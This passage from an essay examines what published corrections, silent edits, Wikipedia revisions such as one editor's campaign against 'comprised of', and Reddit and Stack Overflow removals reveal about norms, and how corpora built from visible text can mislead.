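Newsrooms publish more corrections when they try harder to correct their errors. After National Public Radio (NPR) adopted a vigorous corrections policy in 2008, its corrections page gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. The *New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, when it was inviting corrections by email and a toll-free telephone number. It published 3,500 in 2011, according to iMediaEthics. Slate's columnist suspected that the *Times* had become more diligent rather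 than more careless. NPR's experience supports him, since greater carelessness among its reporters can hardly explain a roughly twentyfold increase within a month.

### Changes without notice

On a website, an editor can also change an article without saying so. In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues saved 608,723 articles from 17 publishers as they appeared and compared them with later copies. The text of 166,712 articles, or 27 per cent, had changed. Of these, 40.5 per cent carried some notice of an update, usually the word "Updated" near the date. On average, fewer than 5 per cent had an editor's note or other explicit correction. The share was 25 per cent at CNN but only 0.7 per cent at the *New York Times*, despite its long daily list of corrections.

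Many of the changes added news to a developing story or tidied the grammar, so these figures are not rates of correction. Other changes mattered a good deal. One article originally had Russian officials forcing people to the western side of the Dnipro river, which a later version changed to the eastern side.

The "Updated" tag is poor evidence that a publisher is admitting to a change. On some sites, most articles had the tag whether or not Tsoukaladelis and colleagues detected a change, and they think software may add it automatically. If so, the tag only looks like a sign that the publisher is following a norm.

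Some silent changes follow a written rule. Under the *Corrections Policy* of Lead Stories, a fact-checking site, staff may silently fix grammar, spelling and style if the information stays the same, but must add a note if a mistake affects a story's conclusion. A newsroom with such a policy can enforce its language norms on every page without publishing a notice. Only four of the 234 *Nikkei* notices concerned grammar, but this is not evidence that *Nikkei* tolerates bad grammar.

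Changes of tone are more controversial. Wilner (2020) reports that some editors defend them as improvements, while critics call them "stealth editing". News organisations have also removed whole stories without explanation, so readers can find neither the error nor a correction. Scientific publishers also make unannounced changes. Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles* (2025) reports 131 cases.

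Archives of earlier versions show silent changes but not the reasons for them. *NewsEdits* (2022) contains 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 outlets. For *NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024), professional journalists labelled 9,200 pairs of sentences with the likely reason for the change, such as a factual correction, a style guide or a preference about tone. A model trained on these labels then classified the rest of the archive, labelling 48 changes as corrections and more than 600,000 as changes of tone. The model was unreliable on rare categories, so the 48 can't be taken as a count of real corrections.

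### One error and a whole corpus

A correction rate of 2 per cent may seem too low for anyone to learn a norm from corrections. But a reader of a corpus needs only a few examples. If each flawed story has a probability q of receiving a correction, the probability that n flawed stories yield at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.019, the chance of at least one correction is 85 per cent for 100 flawed stories and over 99 per cent for 250. Any large collection of news contains far more than 250 flawed stories. Craig Silverman, who collected corrections for his website Regret the Error, told Scanlan (2007) that he read 150 to 200 of them a day. If a large and varied news corpus contained no correction of a wrong date, that would be strong evidence that newspapers don't treat wrong dates as mistakes, unless a filter had removed the notices.

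The formula assumes that all flawed stories have the same, independent chance of a correction, but some publications hardly ever print one. Appelman and Hettinga note in *Errors, Requests, Apologies…* that college newspapers rarely do, and their study of 50 years of corrections at one such paper had just 95 to analyse. If no newspaper ever corrects a certain kind of fault, q is zero and a larger corpus doesn't help.

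The absence of a correction is almost no evidence that an individual story is accurate. According to their sources, 49.1 per cent of the stories in Maier's sample contained an error. Among the stories without a correction, the figure was 48.6 per cent.

A correction also does little to help a reader who sees only the error. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined official corrections to European Union laws, which are easier to trace than those in newspapers. In a dataset for training legal language models, 1,989 of 2,082 officially corrected errors remained uncorrected. Gracia also showed five models the wrong and the right version of 59 passages and asked which one applied. They chose the right one 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. When Gracia gave the date of each version and labelled it as the original or the correction,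 the four larger models were right at least 99 per cent of the time.

The labels made this an easy test, as Gracia acknowledges, and an AI model wrote the questions and did nearly all the reading for the study. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that you can't tell which of two versions of a sentence is the mistake from the versions alone. Newspapers may do better here than the legal dataset, since nearly all the printed corrections in Maier's study also appeared in the papers' electronic archives.

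### Which errors attract corrections

Most correction notices concern names, numbers and dates. Of the 234 in *Nikkei*, 121 concerned a wrong word, most often a name, and 79 a wrong number or date. Only 30 concerned an error that needed more than the replacement of a single word or number. In *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections in the New York Times*, Haslam, Harshman and Prasad found a similar pattern in 576 corrections to articles about Covid-19. Spelling was the most common subject, at 13.5 per cent, followed by locations, dates and vaccines. The median delay before a correction was one day.

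Philip Corbett, the standards editor of the *New York Times*, told CJR that it is easier to establish that the paper wrote "Wednesday" for "Tuesday" than to judge a complaint that a story is "all wrong". If reporters failed to ask someone for a response or left readers with a false impression, the paper would typically publish an editor's note, which can take months.

A 2019 dispute shows how a complaint about substance can end in a corrected date. Glenn Kessler, the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker, objected to a front-page *Times* story about a threat Joe Biden supposedly made on a trip to Ukraine. Kessler argued that Biden gave no such ultimatum on the spot and that the trip took place in December 2015, not March 2016. Six weeks later, after his complaints had spread widely on Twitter, the *Times* corrected the date. It said nobody there had known of his earlier criticism. Tsoukaladelis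 and colleagues describe a similar case in which the *Times* made an article about Elon Musk less negative after publication. The correction it added dealt with other matters, such as a misspelled name.

Someone who knew journalism only from published corrections would rightly conclude that names and dates have to be accurate. They would learn little about fairness or omission, and they might think the *New York Times* less accurate than a college newspaper that never corrects anything.

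They might also misjudge which way reporters err. Haslam and colleagues found that, among corrections about Covid-19 itself, the original text had overstated the situation in 54.7 per cent and understated it in 23.7 per cent. They concluded that when reporters erred, they erred towards greater fear. This follows only if both kinds of error are equally likely to be corrected. If newspapers corrected 4.6 per cent of overstatements and 2 per cent of understatements, equal numbers of each error would produce the same imbalance in the corrections.

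## Wikipedia's edit record and the campaign against "comprised of"

Each time someone saves a change to a Wikipedia article, the site stores the new text as a revision, together with the editor's user name, the time and often the editor's own explanation. Anyone can look up the older revisions, apart from a few that Wikipedia has suppressed. When a newspaper changes a story silently, readers can see the old version only if somebody archived it. English Wikipedia alone receives over 3 million edits a month, according to *Edisum* (Šakota, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), so even if few of them correct anyone's wording, the record contains far more corrections than newspapers print.

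### What one edit leaves behind

Marketplace's *One man's mission to get 'comprised of' off Wikipedia* (2015) gives the example "The monthly jobs report is comprised of two surveys", with "consists of two surveys" as the correction. If an editor made this change on Wikipedia, the article's history would show it as a diff, a comparison of two revisions that marks removed text with a minus sign and added text with a plus sign. Like a good newspaper correction, the diff gives both versions. It shows that the editor preferred the second, but the editor may not have thought the first was a mistake.

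To learn why an editor made a change, one needs the edit summary, a short comment in which the editor can give a reason or link to a rule. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, treats these comments as explicit signals of what editors intend, but they are often missing or vague. Two members of Šakota's team read 100 summaries from August 2023. About 80 per cent described what had changed, but only 30 to 40 per cent gave a reason, and about 35 per cent were misleading, usually because they were vague or covered only part of the edit. More than 500,000 article edits that month had no summary. Software writes some summaries. HotCat, a tool for changing an article's categories, adds one that might name the category an editor has added but not the reason for adding it.

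An editor who disagrees with a change can revert it, which restores an earlier revision. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from the full history of French Wikipedia, finds reverts by comparing a short code computed from each revision's text. If the code matches that of one of the 15 preceding revisions, the new revision counts as a revert and those in between as reverted. For example, if revision 10 has "is comprised of", revision 11 has "consists of", and revision 12 is identical to revision 10, then revision 12 reverts revision 11. But if the person restoring the phrase also adds a comma elsewhere, the codes differ and the method misses the disagreement. Many of the reverts it does find have nothing to do with style, because editors also revert vandalism.

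Editors can argue instead on talk pages, which accompany both articles and user accounts. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 40 per cent of Wikipedia edits go into coordination, such as reaching a consensus. It also mentions an article on clean coal technology in which editors rewrote 39 facts 142 times over three years. Wikipedia's style guide, the Manual of Style, covers general questions of wording and layout, and editors write it and can change it. When an edit summary cites the manual, other editors can look up the rule behind the change and dispute it.

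### Giraffedata

Bryan Henderson, a software engineer from San Jose, California, edits Wikipedia under the name Giraffedata. The Independent reports that he has been removing "comprised of" since December 2007. By February 2015 he had made over 47,000 edits, or about 550 a month. According to Marketplace, he was "almost always" removing the phrase, so the number of removals was probably a little lower. In a July 2012 talk, an employee of the foundation that runs Wikipedia put his total at about 15,000. If that was right, Henderson's pace must have more than tripled afterwards, but the speaker may well have been guessing.

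Henderson's objection is that "comprise" already means "be composed of", so "comprised of" amounts to "composed of of". Language Log's *Can 50,000 Wikipedia edits be wrong?*, a February 2015 post by Mark Liberman, quotes a profile of Henderson by the journalist Andrew McMillen. When the first few people asked why he had changed their text, Henderson told them that the phrase was "not English at all". He was surprised when someone replied that a dictionary accepted the phrase and that he had no right to mess with the article.

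Other editors were divided. In June 2009 one asked Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, to intervene, complaining that Henderson carried on although "numerous editors" had objected. Wales replied that he found Henderson's arguments persuasive, but went no further. McMillen had used the phrase fairly regularly in his published work. He thanked Henderson for correcting him, gave him a barnstar (an award that editors give one another) and promised never to use the phrase again. In the profile, the complaint to Wales appears with a "[sic]" after the misspelling "gramatically", a correction that nobody on either side would have disputed.

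Authorities on usage disagree about "comprised of". Liberman calls the objection to it an invented shibboleth. He says writers have used "comprise" to mean "make up", in both the active and the passive, for hundreds of years, and that the complaint arose a century or two after the usage. He suggests that McMillen should have looked in the *Oxford English Dictionary* or *Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of English Usage*. One of his readers cites the Collins dictionary, Strunk and White, and Bryan Garner's usage guide as condemning the phrase.

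Some of Liberman's evidence is weaker than it looks. His quotations from Dickens and Melville contain the active verb, as in "These observations comprise the whole of the case", and another reader pointed out that someone could accept those sentences and still reject "comprised of". A quotation attributed to Thomas Hardy came from an editor's footnote, as Liberman acknowledged in an update to the post. His counts are stronger evidence. He found about 1,880 instances of "comprised of" in the United States Code and a few hundred thousand in court decisions. Jonathon Owen, the copy editor who studied changes from "which" to "that", added in a comment that the phrase is most frequent in academic writing. A great many educated writers evidently don't regard it as a mistake, or don't know that anyone does.

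People also make the opposite correction. Under the same post, an editor of biomedical papers wrote that she changes other wording to "comprised of" all the time and hadn't known that anyone considered it wrong. A teacher wrote that a student had used "comprised" correctly and another instructor had told her the right phrase was "comprised of". One copy editor had learned in training that the phrase is wrong, while another knew of the objection and ignored it. People who comment on a linguistics blog aren't a representative sample, but their accounts show that professional editors don't share one standard.

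### How much 47,000 corrections prove

Each piece of evidence contributes its full likelihood ratio only if it is independent of the others, and Henderson's edits are not independent. Once we know that he objects to "comprised of", we expect him to remove it again whether or not other Wikipedians share his objection. Each edit after the first therefore has a ratio close to 1, and his 47,000 edits are little stronger evidence of a norm than a handful would be. If 47,000 people had each removed the phrase once, without having read the same complaint, the evidence would be overwhelming.

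Even the ratio for the first edit may be small, because Wikipedia has had tens of thousands of editors and some of them have unusual dislikes. If a proportion p of N editors would campaign against a phrase that nobody else minds, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 30,000 editors and an invented p of one in 10,000, the chance is 95 per cent, so finding a campaigner would be almost no evidence of a norm. If p is one in a million, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and finding one would be informative. Nobody knows the true value of p. The usage guides that condemn "comprised of" are better evidence than Henderson's edits that some people uphold a rule against it, and he may have learned the rule from one of those guides.

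His edits do provide evidence of how commonly the phrase was used. Each removal means that somebody had written "comprised of", and it is unlikely that a few people wrote it tens of thousands of times. The size of the campaign therefore suggests that Wikipedians in general did not avoid the phrase. It doesn't follow that they would defend it, since many people also write "it's" for "its" and accept the correction.

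Counting the distinct correctors is thus the most useful check on a large number of corrections. This matters a good deal on Wikipedia, where the most prolific editor had made 1.45 million edits, according to The Independent. Another useful check is whether other editors restore the old form. Frequent restoration by different people would be strong evidence against a shared norm. A lack of it would be weaker evidence for one, because almost nobody objects to "consists of", so even an editor who finds "comprised of" acceptable has little reason to restore it. One of Liberman's readers argued that Henderson's replacement annoys no one, whereas the original annoys quite a few people. Other editors did at least tolerate Henderson's work for seven years, when they could have tried to have him blocked.

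The remaining check is whether correctors cite a rule that others accept. In the exchanges that Language Log quotes, the two sides appeal to dictionaries, grammar and an author's rights over an article, but nobody cites a Wikipedia rule.

### Wikipedia's written rules

Wikipedia has many rules that editors can cite. Heaberlin and DeDeo (2015), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, started from the page "Assume good faith" and followed links to other pages about how editors should behave. They found 1,976 pages with 17,235 links between them. Only 56 were policies, which all editors should normally follow, and 113 were guidelines, which allow occasional exceptions. Another 1,255 were essays, which have a standard notice saying that some essays represent widespread norms and others only minority views. There were also 182 proposals and 125 humorous pages, which a poorly designed program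 could mistake for rules.

These grades help anyone who uses rule statements as evidence, because a publisher's style guide seldom shows which of its rules people take seriously. Heaberlin and DeDeo also measured each page's importance by its centrality, the probability of being on that page while following links at random and occasionally jumping to an unrelated page. The most central pages were mainly policies and guidelines, led by "Neutral point of view", which dates from December 2001. The twenty most central pages all existed by the end of 2006, and the ranking changed little from year to year, so the founders' generation had already set the main rules when most later editors joined.

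The number of edits to a page and the number of people who had edited it correlated about equally with centrality (0.70 and 0.72). But when Heaberlin and DeDeo included both in a regression with the page's age, its size and the edits to its talk page, the number of people had a large positive coefficient and the number of edits a negative one. They attribute this to pages such as an essay that a single author writes in many stages and that never gains support. Centrality measures links, not whether people obey the rules, so this supports the test of distinct correctors only by analogy. Heaberlin and DeDeo expect rules and practice to diverge in a successful organisation, and they point to a Wikipedia page called "Ignore all rules".

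### Neutrality edits

The neutrality policy tells editors not to state opinions as facts. Editors often cite it in their edit summaries, usually as NPOV, so researchers can search for the corrections that enforce it. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 for which editors had given this kind of reason. They discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence, fixed spelling or grammar, added references, or altered very little or more than half of the words. This left 181,496 before-and-after sentence pairs. In one pair, "the deepest game in the world", said of Go, became "one of the deepest games in the world". In another, gameplay "pilfered from" an earlier game became gameplay "based on" it.

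In a manual check of 500 pairs, 5.6 per cent were judged to be noise. The rest involved biased wording, most often loaded words. So after filtering, an editor's claim to be enforcing neutrality was nearly always plausible. The corpus also covers fifteen years and subjects from philosophy to sport, so it is unlikely to be the work of a single campaigner like Henderson, although only a count of distinct editors would rule out a small group.

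Editors with less than a month's experience made 15 per cent of these edits, compared with 34 per cent of a random sample of 685,000 edits. Pryzant and colleagues infer that neutralising text is difficult and that newcomers leave it to others. But newcomers may also neutralise text without knowing that there is a policy to cite. Šakota and colleagues mention earlier research in which experienced editors were more likely to link to a policy in their edit summaries. A search for "NPOV" misses corrections by editors who did not know the term or did not type it.

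The corpus also contains 385,639 sentences that the editor left unchanged next to a corrected one. Pryzant and colleagues treat them as neutral. In newspapers, the absence of a correction was almost no evidence that a story was accurate. Here it is somewhat stronger evidence of neutrality, because the editor was already looking for bias in that part of the article, but an editor who fixes one sentence doesn't necessarily read the next.

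A correction alone doesn't show whether a later editor agreed with it. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cautions that articles change quickly and that edits studied in isolation can mislead. It describes articles as approaching neutrality over many edits, partly because slanted articles attract editors with opposing views. A later editor may therefore see bias in wording that an earlier editor considered neutral.

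Ashkinaze and colleagues used the corpus to test whether language models could apply the policy. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium, all now old models, an equal mix of biased sentences and editors' rewrites, and asked which were biased. The best accuracy was 64 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Adding the text of the policy or ten examples of editors' decisions made no significant difference. When GPT-4 rewrote biased sentences, it removed 79 per cent of the words that editors had removed, but it also made many other changes. People recruited online nonetheless found the models' rewrites more neutral than the editors'.

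Newer models might do better, but people also find the task hard. In an earlier study cited by Ashkinaze and colleagues, readers identified the biased word in a sentence only 37 per cent of the time. Some of the difficulty may come from mistaken or debatable labels in the corpus. *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a smaller successor, WikiBIAS, which has over 4,000 hand-annotated sentence pairs. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose the older corpus because such curation removes the untidy cases found on Wikipedia. Still, the editors' corrections contain information about the norm that is in neither the sentence nor the written policy.

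### The article without its history

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, distributes current articles and their revision histories separately. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) took references from one download and edits from the other. A corpus builder who wants readable prose has good reason to take only the current articles, or to crawl the pages that visitors see. Even before filtering, that corpus lacks the earlier wording, the edit summaries and the reverts. A dataset made from full histories can still omit much of the argument. *WPTokens* leaves out talk pages, so applied to English Wikipedia, its method would record Henderson's removals but not the appeal to Wales.

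In the current text of a corrected article, "consists of two surveys" looks exactly like a phrase its author chose. Someone who counted "comprised of" across the articles would probably find it rare, because one editor has been removing it, and might wrongly conclude that most of the people who wrote those articles avoid it.

The loss matters less for neutrality, because a crawler can also collect the web page that states the policy. A model could learn the rule from that page and get examples of even-tempered prose from the articles, but neither would show which sentences had needed correcting. The objection to "comprised of" survives mainly on other sites. Liberman's post and its comments repeat the phrase dozens of times, nearly always to discuss it, so a web corpus may contain a lively argument about a phrase that is rare in Wikipedia, where the argument began.

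## Removed comments on Reddit and Stack Overflow

Reddit consists of over a million discussion communities, called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/" and whose moderators are volunteers. When a moderator removes a comment, the marker "[removed]" replaces its text, and there is no page history where readers can find the original. The marker shows that somebody imposed a sanction, but not which words led to it. Researchers have saved large numbers of comments before moderators reached them, so one can compare the comments that moderators removed with those they left up.

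### Site policy, posted rules and unwritten norms

Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)* describes two layers of written rules: a Content Policy that applies to the whole site, and rules that the moderators of each community set and enforce. Reddit also has unwritten norms, which an outsider can infer only from what moderators remove. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) compares the posted rules to the front stage of a theatre and the unwritten norms to the back stage. Moderators sometimes turn a norm into a rule by posting it, but at the time of the study about half of all communities had no posted rules.

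For *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 posted rules from 5,225 communities, using copies of community pages that the Internet Archive saved between April 2018 and December 2023. The language model GPT-4o sorted the rules by subject. On average over the period, 90 per cent of communities had a rule about what people may post, 75 per cent had one against spam or low-quality content, and 72 per cent had one about respect for others. Fewer had rules about format (44 per cent) or about advertising or selling (43 per cent).

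From these rules alone, a reader would correctly learn that most communities object to spam and insults, but would learn little about how moderators respond to criticism, because none of the study's 17 categories covers it. Some communities may have a rule about criticism, which GPT-4o could have classified under respect for others, but a common rule of that kind would probably have had its own category.

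### Eight norms from 2.8 million removals

Chandrasekharan and colleagues wanted to find norms on Reddit whether or not anyone had posted them. They recorded comments as they appeared between May 2016 and March 2017, and checked a day later whether each one was still there. Reddit shows "[removed]" if a moderator or administrator took a comment down and "[deleted]" if the commenter did, so the researchers could leave out comments that users had deleted themselves. They kept the 100 communities with the most removals, which together accounted for 2,831,664 removed comments.

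Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a classifier for each community, a program that predicts from a comment's wording whether that community's moderators would remove it. The training data contained equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. The classifiers averaged 71 per cent on F1, the same measure as in the *Nikkei* test. The researchers then ran every classifier on all 2.8 million removed comments to estimate whether each community's moderators would have removed comments from the other 99.

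*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) accompanies the public release of the data. In it, a comment counts as breaking a site-wide norm if at least 85 of the 100 classifiers predicted its removal. The 2018 study reports a threshold of 96, but its list of norms is nearly the same. A topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, sorted the comments that met the threshold into ten topics. Three annotators then read ten comments from each topic and named the norm those comments seemed to break.

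They found eight norms. Most parts of Reddit seem not to tolerate misogynistic slurs, racist or homophobic hate speech, personal attacks, name-calling (including telling people they are too sensitive), or links to pornography. The other three norms prohibit attacking Reddit or one of its communities, abusing or criticising moderators, and expressing views about Donald Trump that the community opposes.

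The evidence for the norms against slurs and personal attacks is good, because classifiers trained on separate communities agreed about them and many communities post rules to the same effect. The norm about Trump is more doubtful. The comment printed to illustrate it is a string of insults aimed at his supporters, which could have been reason enough for moderators to remove it. Agreement among 85 classifiers also isn't the same as removal by 85 communities. Each classifier uses only the words of a comment, so all of them may flag a comment because of a swear word that happens to accompany the real offence.

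The study also reports 21 norms that groups of communities share and 15 that belong to single communities. Moderators of r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, remove personal anecdotes and explanations based on high-school science. Moderators of r/AskReddit remove comments that cite Wikipedia to support an argument, although no posted rule forbids this. Other findings are harder to believe. The study lists "excessive hedging" as a norm violation in a group of 43 communities that includes r/nba and r/politics, and its example is a mild remark that someone may have misread someone else. People tend to write such remarks in quarrels, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise quarrels, which would make the norm an artefact of the method.

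Moderators also leave most violations in place. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25 per cent of Reddit comments in 2016 broke norms against anti-social behaviour such as personal attacks and bigotry. Moderators removed one in twenty such comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. An insult that is still on the page is therefore almost no evidence that the community accepts insults. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also point out that removed comments don't show norms that nobody has broken, which they call passive norms. If nobody has ever posted a spoiler in a community, its moderators have never had to remove one, and a classifier can't learn that they would.

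### Removals with a stated rule

In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) collected only removals for which a moderator had publicly given the reason. This avoided most of the need for annotators to guess the reason, which they can get wrong. The researchers searched recent comments by moderators of the 100,000 largest communities for replies that cited a rule by number ("this comment violates Rule 2") or repeated its exact text. They then retrieved the removed comments from an archive. Their dataset, NormVio, covers 3,200 communities and contains about 20,000 conversations that end in a removed comment and 32,000 similar ones that don't.

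Park and colleagues grouped the rules into nine types, including format, off-topic content, spam, trolling, harassment and hate speech. Comments that broke rules about incivility and hate speech made up 55 per cent of those removed, and hate speech was a small minority. The rest broke rules that may have nothing to do with offensive language. A language model that learned Reddit's norms only from toxic comments would miss the rules that moderators cited for nearly half of the removals.

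The posted rules were spread fairly evenly across the nine types, but the violations were concentrated on incivility and harassment. Park and colleagues conclude that moderators don't enforce most rules. This may be true, but in their data an unenforced rule would look the same as one that everyone obeys or one that moderators enforce without comment. Another 21,000 removed comments were missing from the archive, so only the rule and the moderator's reply survive for those.

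### Criteria that posted rules leave out

Even when a moderator cites a rule, the rule may not show exactly what is forbidden. "Be civil" can forbid swearing in one community and allow it in another. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) re-examined the removed comments from 2016–17 to find which phrases made removal likely in each community.

They trained one model per community, again on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments. The training procedure cut each comment at random into a run of words and the remainder. "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid" and "You asked … question". The model gave each piece two scores, r for removal and k for keeping, and combined them into a prediction:

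P(removed) = e^(r₁ + r₂) / (e^(r₁ + r₂) + e^(k₁ + k₂))

Because the model had learned to score pieces separately, Kim and colleagues could give it a single phrase and get its probability of removal. They did this for tens of thousands of phrases and compared the results across communities. The word "Russian", for example, scored 0.96 in r/politics, where people used it to accuse one another of being spies, but 0.56 on average.

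They also tested how well the posted rules predict removals. ChatGPT reached an average F1 of 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the posted rules. A conventional classifier trained on each community's past removals reached 0.81. The rules helped in some communities. For r/fantasyfootball, whose members manage imaginary teams of real players, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, while the trained classifier scored 0.82. For r/Games, they raised it from 0.57 to 0.70, while the trained classifier scored 0.85. The rules closed about a third of the gap between ChatGPT's name-only score and the classifier's score in the first community, and nearly half in the second. These fractions are rough because each test used only 100 comments per community, and a newer model might make better use of the rules.

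Some of the hidden criteria were applications of a posted rule. In r/fantasyfootball, which has a rule against separate threads about one's own team, the phrases "should I use" and "thinking about starting" strongly predicted removal. In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies predicted removal. Kim and colleagues read the comments and found that moderators had often removed them for criticising game companies. A newcomer could hardly have foreseen this from rules about civility or low-quality posts. Place names such as "Utah" also strongly predicted removal there, probably because moderators are strict about off-topic discussion.

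A phrase can predict removal without anyone objecting to it. "Utah" predicts removal in r/Games, for example, but nobody there considers the word a mistake, and Kim and colleagues warn that their models may have learned accidental associations. So the scores are better at showing where a community's practice departs from its posted rules than what the unwritten rule is.

### Complaints about the moderators

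The norm against criticising moderators affects the evidence for all the others. In Chandrasekharan and colleagues' first example, the writer swears at the moderators, so the example doesn't show whether polite criticism would also have been removed. Kim and colleagues examined this with 50 chatbot-written comments that contained the word "mod" but no blame or criticism. Of 60 community models, 16 predicted the removal of all 50.

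Those comments were artificial, so Kim and colleagues also counted real ones. In 16 per cent of communities, moderators had removed over 90 per cent of comments containing "mod", and in 34 per cent they had removed over 80 per cent.

These rates need adjusting, because half of the comments in the dataset were removed ones, while moderators normally remove only about 5 per cent. If the count used this balanced dataset, as the description suggests, a rate of 90 per cent means that "mod" was nine times as frequent in removed comments as in surviving ones. On the site itself, the odds of removal for a comment with "mod" would then be:

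9 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47

This corresponds to a probability of about 32 per cent. By the same calculation, 80 per cent in the dataset becomes about 17 per cent on the site. These figures are approximate because removal rates differ between communities. A removal rate of 32 per cent is still more than six times the normal rate, but it means most comments mentioning moderators stayed up even in many of the strictest communities.

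The effect on the visible record depends on how the removals fall on critics and supporters. Let c be the share of comments about enforcement that are critical, r the rate at which moderators remove critical comments and s the rate at which they remove the others. The critical share of what remains is:

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)(1 − s)]

Suppose opinion is evenly divided and moderators remove 5 per cent of the supportive comments. If they remove 32 per cent of the critical ones, criticism makes up 42 per cent of the visible comments instead of 50. If they remove 90 per cent, it makes up about 10 per cent. The true removal rate for critical comments is probably above 32 per cent, since that figure also covers neutral mentions, but nobody has measured it.

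The visible record overstates consent. On Shapiro's reading of Hart, one sign that people accept a rule is that they don't criticise others for enforcing it. A reader who finds no such criticism on Reddit can't tell whether people accept the enforcement or moderators have deleted the objections. The removal notices of AutoModerator, a program that many communities use to enforce their rules, also refer people with questions directly to the moderators, and complaints sent this way never appear on a public page.

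Leibmann and colleagues used surviving public posts and comments about governance to measure how communities regard their moderators. They found that opinion improved immediately after a community added a rule, but the improvement typically faded after about six months. If a community removes hostile comments before an archive can save them, this kind of measure will be too favourable.

### Thanks and apologies on Stack Overflow

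Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, removes comments that most people would consider polite. Its policy is to keep pages useful to later readers, so it treats comments such as "Thanks, works perfectly" as clutter. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020), in *Norm violation in online communities*, collected comments posted on 2 December 2019 under questions about Java and Python and checked which of them later disappeared. About 9 per cent were gone within a month and 14 per cent within two.

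By mid-February, 3,221 Stack Overflow comments had disappeared. Of these, 12 per cent expressed thanks, 2 per cent apologised and 2 per cent welcomed a newcomer. Cheriyan and colleagues classed the other 84 per cent as "no longer needed", apart from nine comments that were personal harassment. They infer that the site has a norm against pleasantries. The percentages don't prove this, because they don't show what share of the surviving comments were pleasantries. If that share was also 16 per cent, pleasantries were no more likely to disappear than other comments. The site's stated policy and a thread titled "No Thanks, Damn It!" on Meta Stack Overflow, its separate discussion site, are better evidence of the norm.

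The deletion is incomplete. *The Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* (2018) describes a thread that still contained the asker's thank-you comments to two people who had answered. But a crawler that visits an old page will find fewer pleasantries than people wrote, and no sign in the thread that anyone objected to them.

The deleted comments show that many programmers thank each other, but a reader who sees only the remaining text might conclude that they seldom do. The reader might instead correctly suspect a norm against thanks, but the pages alone give little reason to prefer this explanation to a habit of brevity, because they contain almost no sanctions. Thanks could also be rare in the text because the program that built the corpus skipped the comments, or dropped short or low-voted ones.

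Apologies are among the best signs that a norm exists, but Stack Overflow treats them as noise, so they can be deleted. Requests for correction can disappear too, because a comment that points out a mistake has served its purpose once the author edits the answer. *The Evolution of Stack Overflow Posts* quotes a post author who replied "You are right I have changed the example accordingly". If moderators or the participants delete such an exchange, the thread shows only the corrected example.

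Some Reddit communities appear to have a similar norm. Chandrasekharan and colleagues list comments that only express thanks as violations in two groups totalling 21 communities, and in r/AskReddit and r/askscience. They suggest that these comments help the two people talking but add nothing for anyone else. This evidence also comes from classifiers' predictions, so it is weaker than Stack Overflow's explicit policy.

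### Removals that don't express a judgement

Moderators sometimes remove comments that broke no norm. When they remove a comment, they often remove its replies too, including replies that objected to it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues first collected 4.6 million removed comments, of which 1,051,623, or 23 per cent, were replies to other removed comments. They discarded these replies. A researcher who kept them and treated every removal as a sanction would have counted some people who defended a norm as people who broke it.

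Software makes most of the removals on Reddit. Reddit reports that moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and that automated systems handled 68.6 per cent of these. AutoModerator, for example, can remove anything that contains a word on a list. A person decides what the rule is, but one decision can produce thousands of removals, so these should count roughly as one piece of evidence, like Bryan Henderson's many edits against "comprised of". Android Authority (2026) adds that the person who wrote an AutoModerator rule may have left the community years ago. The program would then be enforcing a standard that perhaps nobody there still holds, and the pattern of removals would be an artefact of the old rule.

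Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't separate automated removals from human ones, and doing so is likely to become harder. Reddit has tested a tool called Rules Hub in over 700 communities and plans to offer it more widely later in 2026. It uses language models to decide whether a post goes against the intent of a rule, and moderators can let it remove posts without review. A removal made without review would be evidence of the model's interpretation of the rule, which moderators may not share.

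Many removals come without explanation. The annotators in the 2018 study examined 100 topics across all the groups of communities and couldn't identify the norm in 32, partly because they saw the comments without the surrounding conversation. Explained removals may also be unrepresentative. If 6.25 per cent of comments were anti-social in 2016 and moderators removed one in twenty of those, these removals amounted to about 0.3 per cent of all comments. Kim and colleagues estimate that moderators remove about 5 per cent of all comments, so anti-social behaviour would account for only about one removal in sixteen. In NormVio, incivility and hate speech account for over half. The samples and definitions differ, but moderators may well explain removals for rudeness more often than removals for bad formatting.

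An unexplained removal may also reflect one moderator's taste. The removals of criticism in r/Games could come from a whole team with a settled policy or from one person tired of arguments about game companies. On Wikipedia, one can check this by counting the editors who made a correction. Silent removals on Reddit cannot be checked this way because the "[removed]" marker does not name the moderator.

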